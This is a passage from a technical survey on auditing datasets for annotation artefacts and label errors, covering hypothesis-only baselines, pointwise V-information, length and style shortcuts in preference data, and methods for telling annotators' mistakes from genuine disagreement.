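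Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69%. On another of the six, it scored 87%, higher than the best published result for models that read both sentences (81%). On the remaining four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the test doesn't always find a shortcut.

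Having a language model write the examples doesn't prevent artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation set but 88% on one that GPT-4 wrote. Apparently, GPT-4's sentences contain much the same clues as the crowdworkers', and those clues predict the labels even more reliably.

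### Measuring one attribute at a time

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measurement in bits. To find out how much information one attribute of the input carries about the label, an auditor would:

1. Write a transformation τ that keeps the attribute and discards the rest. Deleting the premise keeps only the hypothesis, and shuffling the words keeps the vocabulary but discards the order.
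2. Apply τ to every training and held-out input.
3. Fine-tune a new copy of the pretrained model on the transformed inputs. The null model stays the same, because the labels have not changed.
4. Compute the PVI of each held-out example from these two models, and average the scores to estimate I_V(τ(X) → Y).
5. Compare the result with the usable information in the original input.

Retraining matters because a model trained only on pairs of sentences might do badly on a single sentence just because the format is unfamiliar. The auditor wants to know what a model could learn from the attribute, rather than how well a particular model performs without the rest of the input.

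The table gives the mean PVI, in bits, for each SNLI label, computed with BERT-base. The three labels are about equally common, so the highest possible PVI is about 1.58 bits.

| Input | True given the premise | Possibly true | False given the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
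| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone supplies almost half of the bits that BERT gets from both sentences together. The premise alone supplies practically none, as expected, since workers wrote all three kinds of hypothesis for the same caption. Shuffling the words removes only about 6% of the bits, even though word order determines who did what to whom. Words that appear in both sentences help most when the hypothesis is true, probably because the easiest way to write a true hypothesis is to copy part of the caption.

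The scores for parts of an input don't have to add up to the score for the full input. The premise provides no usable information alone, but roughly 0.6 of the 1.2 bits BERT gets from the full input depend on it. The score for the full input isn't an upper limit either, as the decryption example showed.

The same comparison works for single examples. Suppose two SNLI examples each have a PVI of 1.4 bits, and a hypothesis-only model gives one of them 1.3 bits and the other 0.1. Their original scores are identical, but a model could solve the first without reading the premise, while the second is easy for a reason that involves both sentences.

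Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked at DWMW17, the dataset behind the earlier example about African-American English, which labels posts as "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The full posts contain 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT. When the researchers removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, including common racial and homophobic slurs, 0.490 bits remained. Those 50 words therefore provide about two thirds of the information BERT can use to predict the label, so a classifier could do well on this dataset while missing hateful posts that contain no slurs. The researchers describe removing the other words "post hoc", which may mean that they scored the shortened posts with a model trained on full ones. If so, retraining on the shortened posts would probably have recovered more than 0.490 bits.

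### Which words carry the label

Fine-tuning a new model for every word in the vocabulary would cost far too much. To find individual giveaway words, Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore keep the original model *g′*, delete one token from the input and measure how much more surprising the recorded label becomes:

score of token *t* = average of [−log₂ *g′*[*x* without *t*](*y*) + log₂ *g′*[*x*](*y*)]

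The average covers the examples that contain *t* and have the label of interest. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 with the word and 0.2 without it, the word scores 2 bits on that example.

In DWMW17, the top five words for "hate speech" were all slurs, with scores between 3.3 and 3.8 bits. In CoLA, the words that most strongly indicated an ungrammatical sentence included "is", "was", "of" and "to", at about 2 to 2.7 bits each. No word was a strong sign of a grammatical sentence.

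A high score shows that the model depends on a word, but the dependence may be reasonable. For example, CoLA labels "Sue gave to Bill a book" ungrammatical. Deleting "to" makes the sentence grammatical, so a good model *should* then give the old label a lower probability. The method can also miss an artefact that appears several times in one text. If a response contains three apologies, deleting a word from one may leave the model's prediction unchanged.

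### What a suspected artefact leaves over

An auditor who suspects one feature can also ask how much the rest of the input adds to it. *Conditional* V-information, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, answers this question:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and X)

B is the information the predictor already has. The auditor estimates the two terms by fine-tuning one model on B alone and another on B and X joined into a single text, then subtracting the second model's average surprise on held-out data from the first's. Subtracting one feature's usable information from another's would not work, because the result could be negative, and an additional fact cannot reduce the information available to a good predictor.

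Ethayarajh and colleagues used this measure to check whether the offensive words in DWMW17 predict the label only because they make a post sound negative. They took B to be the post's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative, according to an automatic classifier) and X to be its offensive words. Given the sentiment, the words still contributed 0.482 of their original 0.490 bits, so sentiment explains very little of their predictive power.

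In a preference audit, B could be the lengths of the two responses. Suppose a model given only the lengths has an average surprise of 0.95 bits, and a model given the lengths and the full text has an average surprise of 0.75 bits. Length alone then provides 0.05 bits, and the text adds another 0.20.

A single pair can also get such a score if the length-only model replaces the null model in the PVI formula. If the length-only model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.70 and the full model gives it 0.75, the ordinary PVI is 0.58 bits, but the text adds only 0.10 bits to what the lengths already predict.

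### Word counts in safety datasets

Safety labels seem especially open to word-level shortcuts, because many dangerous requests mention dangerous things. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, examined 26 public safety datasets, ranging from BeaverTails to collections of prompt-injection attacks. They tested whether a classifier that sees only how often each word appears in a text could separate the labels. As in cross-fitting, they kept related texts, such as those from the same conversation or template, in the same fold. They could score 14 of the datasets this way.

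They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen unsafe text higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't rise just because one label is more common, so it is useful when few texts in a dataset are unsafe.

Classifiers based on word counts reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 datasets. Wu and Wei conclude that words alone separate the labels of each dataset. That is fair for scores near 1.00 but generous for 0.70, where the classifier ranks a pair of texts with different labels in the wrong order three times in ten. Even the high scores don't prove that the labels are bad. Someone who asks how to build a bomb will probably use the word "bomb", and a classifier should use that word as evidence.

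The shortcut causes trouble when a dataset contains few harmless texts with the same words. A classifier may then learn that "kill" means danger and flag a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, attribute such false alarms to a shortage of safe texts that sound sensitive. They added harmless medical, legal and political texts with sensitive keywords to the training data for their own safety classifier, and reduced the number of harmful examples dominated by particular terms. The classifier did well on English benchmarks, but it is unclear how much these changes contributed, because the ablations vary the languages and the synthetic data instead.

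Wu and Wei address this by building datasets from *minimal pairs*, two examples that are identical except for the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one asks the same about "stage money". The words "printer", "notes" and "home" appear in both requests, so a model cannot use them to predict the label.

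Minimal pairs can introduce artefacts of their own. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the harmful requests and their harmless twins, and the median pair differs by seven words, which is enough for Claude's writing habits to create new differences between the two versions. When the writing ended, the pairs with "never" only in the harmful version outnumbered those with it only in the harmless version by 13,896, out of roughly 520,000 pairs, even though Wu and Wei had been tracking such words as Claude wrote and steering later pairs in the other direction. A further round of edits reduced this difference to 7,377 pairs.

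### Length and style in preference data

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut in preference data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and tried several ways to make the models rely less on length. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical answers. RLCD's labels are synthetic. A model wrote one response in each pair to a prompt designed to produce good answers and the other to a prompt designed to produce bad ones.

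| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model: accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model: correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| After balancing lengths: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| After balancing lengths: correlation | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| After dropping the easy half: accuracy | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
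| After dropping the easy half: correlation | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

In the labels, the preferred response is only slightly more likely to be the longer one. A predictor given only which response is longer would gain about 0.01 bits on WebGPT, 0.03 on Stack and 0.05 on RLCD. Yet the trained reward models' scores correlate strongly with length, and most strongly on WebGPT, where length predicts the labels least. A model may therefore still rely on an artefact that is estimated to carry little usable information.

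Singhal and colleagues used a version of the data map to look for an explanation in the training dynamics. They averaged each training pair's reward gap over several epochs and sorted the pairs into bins. Most pairs had an average gap near zero, so the reward model had learned little about them. The longer response had usually won in pairs with large positive gaps, and the shorter one in pairs with large negative gaps, where the model had confidently predicted the wrong winner. Apparently, length was easier to learn than any other feature of the responses, and the model relied on it whenever it made a confident prediction.

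The artefact therefore affects both ends of the ranking. An auditor who starts with the lowest scores would mostly read pairs in which somebody preferred the shorter response, perhaps for good reason. Flipping those labels would make the dataset favour long responses even more. The earlier broken-link example illustrated the same danger, which appears here in real preference data.

Reinforcement learning passed the bias toward length on to the assistants. Factors other than longer responses accounted for only 2% of the increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. The resulting assistants beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a reward model did, for example 64% of the time against 63% on RLCD. The judges were language models, which may favour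 length. But that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight responses did worse in all three settings, even though those responses were often longer. The experiments used Llama 7B, a small model by current standards, so a current reward model may learn other features more easily.

Both changes to the data in the table had drawbacks. Balancing the lengths nearly removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by eight or nine points, almost to chance on WebGPT. On RLCD, balancing barely affected the correlation. The assistant trained on the balanced Stack data gave shorter answers than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons with the assistant trained normally, but on RLCD the balanced version won only 44%. Dropping the easy half of the pairs reduced accuracy on every dataset and left most of the correlation in place on WebGPT and RLCD. The remaining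 pairs had low gaps, so they probably included a higher share of wrong labels.

Formatting affects labels as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that merges several preference datasets. When only one response used a list or similar structure, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. These labels may still be correct, since a list can make an answer easier to read.

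Training on preference data doesn't always increase how much a model rewards style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo record which of 19 features each dialogue had, then used regression to estimate how many points of reward each feature was worth, which they call its *feature imprint*. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 points before training to 2.09 after it, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. On this measure, the model learned mainly what the dataset's creators intended.

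The reward model was still somewhat sensitive to style. When Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the dataset while keeping the meaning, the reward model's agreement with the recorded labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect, and it was small. Making the chosen response less positive multiplied by 1.13 the odds that the reward model would switch to disagreeing with the label. The feature imprint describes the reward model's scores, not the labels, so it cannot show how many bits each feature contributes to predicting which response people chose.

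### Predicting preferences without the prompt

The closest equivalent of a hypothesis-only test for preference data would be to train a reward model on the responses without the prompts and measure how much usable information remains. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The length rule is the nearest substitute, since it predicts up to 63% of labels without using the prompt or the content of the responses.

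Some indirect evidence suggests that making reward models use the prompt can improve them. Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which the preferred response was one that annotators had *rejected* for that prompt, and the other was a response chosen for a different prompt. A poor answer to the question is usually better than a good answer to a different question, but a model cannot detect this without using the prompt. Adding these pairs cut the correlation between reward and length to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy was the same or slightly higher on all three datasets. The effect on the assistants trained with these reward models was mixed.

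A high score on a prompt-free test would be harder to interpret than a high hypothesis-only score. SNLI's labels describe a relation between two sentences, so a model shouldn't be able to predict them well from one sentence. But many preferences depend on the responses alone. If one response contains a false date or gives instructions for making a poison, most annotators will reject it whatever the prompt was. The auditor would therefore have to look at which pairs the prompt-free model gets right. Success would be suspicious on pairs where the better response depends on what the user asked for, such as "explain photosynthesis" or "explain photosynthesis in one sentence".

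### When a predictive feature is a legitimate cue

Poliak and colleagues raise the same point about their own method. A model that uses world knowledge to reject a hypothesis shows some understanding, even if it never saw the premise. For example, one of their datasets contains the sentence "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a reader who knows about guard dogs can doubt without any context. Their 2018 model scored no better than chance on that dataset. A current language model might do much better, and its success would come from knowledge rather than an artefact.

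Gururangan and colleagues add that an artefact doesn't make any single example incorrect. Dogs are animals, so a true hypothesis that replaces "dog" with "animal" has the right label and teaches the model a fact. The problem is that such words appear too often with one label across the dataset. An auditor who reads the easiest examples one at a time will therefore mostly find correct labels, and deleting those examples can do harm. If someone removed every false hypothesis containing the word "no", the word would appear almost entirely in true and possible hypotheses, creating a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such features across the labels instead.

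Measuring bits cannot show whether a feature is legitimate. In the earlier example about boiling an egg, a newer model gives better instructions and also ends with an offer of further help. If the two always occur together, each provides 1 bit about the label on its own and nothing once the other is known. No analysis of that dataset could show which of them a reward model has learned to use.

An auditor can tell a legitimate cue from a shortcut by making new examples that change only the suspected feature, then checking whether careful people and the model change their preferences. If both do, the feature is a legitimate cue, but if only the model does, it is using a shortcut. For the egg instructions, the auditor would move the closing offer from the better response to the worse one.

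Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this test for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to strengthen the feature. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork.

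How often the reward models disagreed with people varied sharply by feature. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but most people liked the lists too, so the models contradicted the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models contradicted the majority more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. The average contradiction rate across all five features was 39.4%. The features correlated positively with the reward models' choices, at 0.36 on average, but slightly negatively with people's choices, at −0.12.

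Flattery is a particular concern for datasets that language models have labelled. Large commercial models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If such a judge labels a dataset, flattery will predict the labels. A similar model used later to audit the dataset will predict those labels easily, so the audit will place the examples at the safe end of the ranking.

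The test is reliable only if each rewrite changes just the feature being tested. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples of added length, the short response says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol, so a model that prefers it may be responding to the extra information rather than the length. Agreement between people and the model shows only that they share a preference. Three people who like a confident tone can all miss the same factual error, so labels that depend on facts or specialist knowledge need expert judges.

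Once the test has identified a shortcut, the same rewritten pairs can serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on additional pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

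## Whether a score can tell a wrong label from a real disagreement

The labels at the low end of the ranking are those to which the model gives little probability, and an auditor has to decide which of them are mistakes. Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B, and the reward model is calibrated, so it gives A a probability of 80%. A label recording a preference for B then has a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.2, or −1.32 bits, whether the annotator actually prefers B or prefers A and clicked the wrong button.

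An annotator who picks B by mistake and one who really prefers B leave identical records. The prompt, responses, label and model's probability are all the same, so any score computed from them is the same too. A data map doesn't help, because the probabilities from earlier in training are also identical. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. With one label per pair, a dataset in which everyone prefers A but a fifth of the labels are mistakes looks the same as one in which nobody makes mistakes but a fifth of annotators prefer B, however large the datasets are.

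A score can still be evidence of whether a vote is a mistake or a sincere disagreement. If annotators slip on 5% of votes, 100 of them would cast 23 votes for B on the pair above, 19 sincere and 4 slips. On a pair where everybody prefers A, they would cast 5 votes for B, all slips. A calibrated model would score the B votes at −1.12 bits on the first pair and −3.32 on the second. Very low scores are therefore better evidence of a mistake, as long as few pairs have a sincere minority of 5%.

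### Human label variation

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much of what researchers treat as noise is information. Plank uses "human label variation" for cases where annotators give different but plausible labels, and avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that at most one side can be right. Labels may vary because an example is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, or several answers are correct. Plank counts labels that result from slips of attention as errors.

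On this view, taking a majority vote or dropping contested examples throws away part of what the annotators reported. Plank cites one study of natural language inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and another in which training only on high-agreement examples worsened performance. But Plank also lists separating errors from variation as an unsolved problem, and an auditor can't use the argument to decide which of the two a particular label is.

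### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) let its annotators decide which of their labels were mistakes. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explained labels.

At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with the names removed. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors, or about 15%.

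In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator labeled this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The same annotator later rejected that explanation, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so the annotators disagreed about whether the label was an error.

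Self-rejection is also an imperfect sign of a mistake. An annotator may reject a clumsy explanation for a defensible label, or abandon a sound view after reading someone else's explanation. Still, self-rejection fits the definition of a mislabelled example more closely than a majority vote does.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well different methods ranked the errors first among the 878 labels. For the data maps, they trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on the first-round labels. Metadata Archaeology compares each label's loss during training with the losses of labels already known to be right or wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated how likely each explanation was to make sense. The human rankings used either the number of people who chose a label or the number of approvals its explanations received from the other annotators.

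To calculate average precision in the table, we take the share of errors among the labels read so far each time the reader reaches an error, then average those shares. The last column shows average precision when labels are sorted first by how many of the four annotators chose them, and the method is used only to break ties. All figures are percentages.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the first 100 | Average precision, sorted by votes first |
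|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 | – |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7 | 18.3 | 44.2 |
| Data map, confidence | 22.8 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| Data map, variability | 22.3 | 22.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Votes from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35.0 | 49.8 |
| Votes from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| Total approvals from other annotators | 46.5 | 47.0 | 47.8 |

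Data-map confidence, the score closest to PVI, did slightly better than chance. About 24 of its first 100 labels were errors. Roughly half were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label, and the rest were the only valid label for their pair. Since about half of all the labels belong to pairs with more than one valid label, the data map did little to separate errors from variation.

The test put data maps at a disadvantage. The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and 500 pairs are very few to train on. GPT-4 also read the explanations, which the data maps did not use.

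The definition of an error, however, favored vote counts. A label that one person gave becomes an error if that person rejects the explanation, whereas a label that four people gave requires four rejections. The last column is therefore more informative. Among labels with the same number of votes, the data map still helped identify errors, raising average precision from 40.8% to 50.4%, the best result of all. A difficulty score may therefore be most useful to an auditor who already has several labels per example.

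### Newer models and other definitions of error

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to replace the human explanations as well. They had four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families write explanations for every possible label and then score them. The best setup, in which Llama 3.3 70B saw the explanations from all four models, reached an average precision of 26.8%, below GPT-4's 31.3% with human explanations. No other setup beat the data map's 22.8%. The best models of 2026 are far ahead of these and might do considerably better.

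Zuo and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict how 100 crowdworkers had divided their votes on other sentence pairs. Removing the labels that annotators had themselves rejected lowered BERT's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.55. Removing labels that the language models rejected raised F1 to between 0.59 and 0.64, but didn't bring the predicted vote shares any closer to the crowd's. The crowd's votes presumably include mistakes too, so a classifier trained on cleaner labels could match them less closely without being worse at classifying the sentence pairs.

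Whether labelling errors are more common on ambiguous examples depends on how an error is defined. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions on the same annotations. When an error was any departure from the consensus label, ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by about nine. When an error was a label that its own annotator later rejected, ambiguity multiplied the odds by 0.68, so errors were *less* common on ambiguous examples. The first result is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous examples from the pattern of annotations. Even so, an audit score that mainly finds ambiguous examples will look good when tested against consensus labels and poor when tested against annotators' later rejections of their own labels.

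### Divided preferences

Annotators have more room to disagree sincerely about preference pairs than about sentence inference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and the unfiltered version of HelpSteer2 has three to five. Annotators favoured opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where every annotator had only a slight preference or none.

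The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common, a factor in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a factor in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Some of the MultiPref pairs involved safety, such as a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response answered and the other objected.

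Errors in a response contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. These are mistakes in the responses, not in the annotators' labels, but an annotator who overlooks a false statement may well choose the response that contains it. Most divided pairs therefore seem to reflect differences in taste or interpretation, as Yeh, Wang and colleagues found for HH-RLHF, but in a sizeable minority an annotator may have missed an error.

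Zhang and colleagues found that a small absolute gap between a reward model's scores for two responses did not predict that annotators were strongly divided over the pair. Their own Bradley-Terry models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than chance, and two large published reward models had AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help. These results give an auditor little reason to expect sincere minority votes to score near zero and slips to score far below it.

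It is generous to assume that the reward model is calibrated. If annotators split evenly on a pair but the model gives A a probability of 90%, every vote for B scores −2.32 bits. That looks like strong evidence of a mistake, even though half of all careful annotators would choose B.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a distribution for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts the mean and spread of the rewards different people would give, and classifies a pair as divided when the spreads are large compared with the difference in means. Trained on all the votes, it reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version predicts the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 and reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, and both versions need several labels per pair for training. They also only detect divided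 pairs, so they cannot show whether a particular vote was a mistake.

### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no preference until someone asks for one, and then make one up on the spot. Labels produced this way are neither slips nor settled views. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these to involve no real preference and 14 to involve a preference that depended on which consideration came to mind. The contradictions are plain, but the classification rests on the researchers' own reading.

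Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a safety dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). In that dataset, 100 people each rated harmfulness from 0 to 100 on the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline.

Their appendix supports a smaller figure for the effect of removing inconsistent raters. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, meaning a rating above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the *less* consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to add the effects of these two opposite filters, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

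The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. But PluriHarms includes mild and severe prompts on the same theme by design. Someone who rates a mild self-harm prompt at 20 and a severe one at 80 tends to look less consistent than someone who rates both at 80, although the first person may be judging more carefully.

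This could also help explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. People who consider everything on a sensitive theme harmful would give high ratings that vary little within the theme. Filtering by this measure could therefore replace one sincere way of judging harm with another. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether such filtering improves a reward model.

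A separate check in the same study is easier to interpret. It used three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Li, Mire and colleagues instead treat the disagreement in the PluriHarms ratings as a reflection of different values. They found that people who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings and more educated people lower ones. By themselves, the traits they measured explain about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits are included. Much of the rest could come from unstable answers as well as from differences in values that the questionnaires missed.

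### What deleting minority votes costs

If an auditor deletes every low-scoring label, the training data no longer shows that people disagree. When 80% of annotators prefer response A and 20% prefer B, the reward gap that best fits the votes is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Once the votes for B are deleted, that gap has no upper limit, and training pushes the model's predicted preference for A toward 100%, even though a fifth of annotators chose B. Agreement in the cleaned dataset also rises, which can make the cleaning look successful.

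The minority label may be the only correct one. If three annotators miss a false statement in a response and a fourth notices it, the fourth annotator's label contradicts the majority and may get a low score. The same can happen when one annotator recognises a coded request for drugs and the others take it literally.

Relabelling with a language model can remove minority views just as thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs in which one response complied with a request, the other refused, and annotators disagreed about which was better. A language-model judge chose the compliant response in 68% of these pairs and the refusal in 18%, and the rest were ties. If an auditor let such a judge relabel these pairs, most of the votes for refusing would disappear from the dataset.

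### The reply that scores only guide review

Defenders of difficulty scores can answer that a ranking doesn't delete anything. Weber-Genzel and colleagues present theirs partly as a guide to which labels people should recheck. If a sincere minority vote ranks near the top, it takes a reviewer a minute to check and stays in the dataset. Even a weak ranking saves work when used this way, since a reviewer reading at random would need to check about 313 labels to find as many errors as GPT-4 placed in its first 100.

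This is a good reply, but it depends on how the reviewers judge the labels. A reviewer with typical tastes who simply picks the better response will choose A on the 80–20 pair four times in five, and so mark most of the sincere votes for B as wrong. Reviewers should instead ask whether a careful person could defend the recorded label. The same problem affects the finding that GPT-4 rejected most of the lowest-gap labels in HH-RLHF, since a second opinion can't show whether the first was a mistake. The reply also doesn't cover methods that act on the scores without review, such as flipping the lowest-scoring tenth of labels or reducing their influence with Hölder-DPO.

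Review can also bias a dataset even when every decision seems reasonable. Reviewers who read only the lowest-scoring examples rarely see labeling mistakes that agree with the pattern the model has learned. If they correct only the mistakes they see, the labels shift towards the majority view.

### What extra evidence would settle a case

Most public datasets don't contain the information needed to tell a wrong label from a real disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or publish only a combined label. An auditor therefore usually has to collect new evidence about the examples a score has flagged.

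Labels from more people can help show whether a pair is contested. Suppose a pair has a recorded vote for B, and an auditor asks four more annotators to label it. If everyone prefers A but 5% of votes are slips, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four will choose B. If a fifth of annotators vote for B, that chance is 59%. Four extra votes are therefore informative but often not decisive.

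In a simpler setting, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new labels per image for a sample of MNIST handwritten digits. The new labels varied on 40% of the images, but the majority label differed from the original on only about 3%. An auditor who treated all variation as error would have flagged mostly correct labels. Collecting several judgements also lets developers handle wrong labels and real disagreements separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model whose developers filter out logically inconsistent annotations but keep differences of judgement, which the model represents as a spread of possible rewards.

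Asking the same person again gives more direct evidence of a slip. An annotator who chooses B again probably meant it the first time, while one who switches to A either slipped or has no stable preference. A third answer or a short conversation may be needed to find out which. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest building repeats into the original task, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answer. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task that costs $5,000 would add $250. Those repeats are enough to estimate how often each annotator changes their mind, but they don't directly test the labels that were not repeated.

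Annotator identities, which can be anonymous codes, let an auditor send a label back to the person who gave it. They can also show that one annotator cast most of the votes for short responses, in which case those votes probably reflect a consistent preference. Chew and colleagues use identities and repeated rounds to estimate how much error comes from the example, the annotator and the occasion. In the sentence-inference data, all three contributed, and the example contributed most. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. It recovered the true labels better than standard ways of combining votes, but this was on synthetic data, where the true labels were known.

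Written reasons can expose a mistake that repeated labeling would miss. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "brief" will give the same label every time, and only an explanation will reveal the misunderstanding. Other people can also use the reasons to judge whether a minority label is defensible, as in the second round of VariErr.

They take a lot of time, however. Each of the four VariErr annotators spent about 41 hours on 500 sentence pairs, or nearly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. At that rate, a team could not examine a whole preference dataset, and even a shortlist of 5,000 pairs would take about 1,640 hours. An auditor could instead collect extra votes on the shortlist first, and ask for reasons only where those votes don't settle the case.

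## How far the scores depend on the model that computes them

Because PVI is defined relative to a model family V, the same example should sometimes score differently under two families. A word-count classifier, for instance, receives identical input for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so an example whose label depends on who bit whom will probably score lower with it than with a language model.

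The scores' dependence on the model may be useful to a developer who wants to know which pairs are hard for a particular model. It is a problem for an auditor, because whether an annotator mislabeled a pair doesn't depend on which model later scores it. If two models flag largely different pairs, much of each list probably reflects the model rather than the labels.

Scores also vary when V stays the same, because the result of fine-tuning depends on the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. This second kind of variation is unintended, and an auditor should try to remove it.

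### Correlations on SNLI and CoLA

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI scores computed with four language models: BERT-base, DistilBERT, BART-base and GPT2-small. On SNLI, the Pearson correlations between different models' scores were above 0.80. On CoLA, they were between 0.40 and 0.65.

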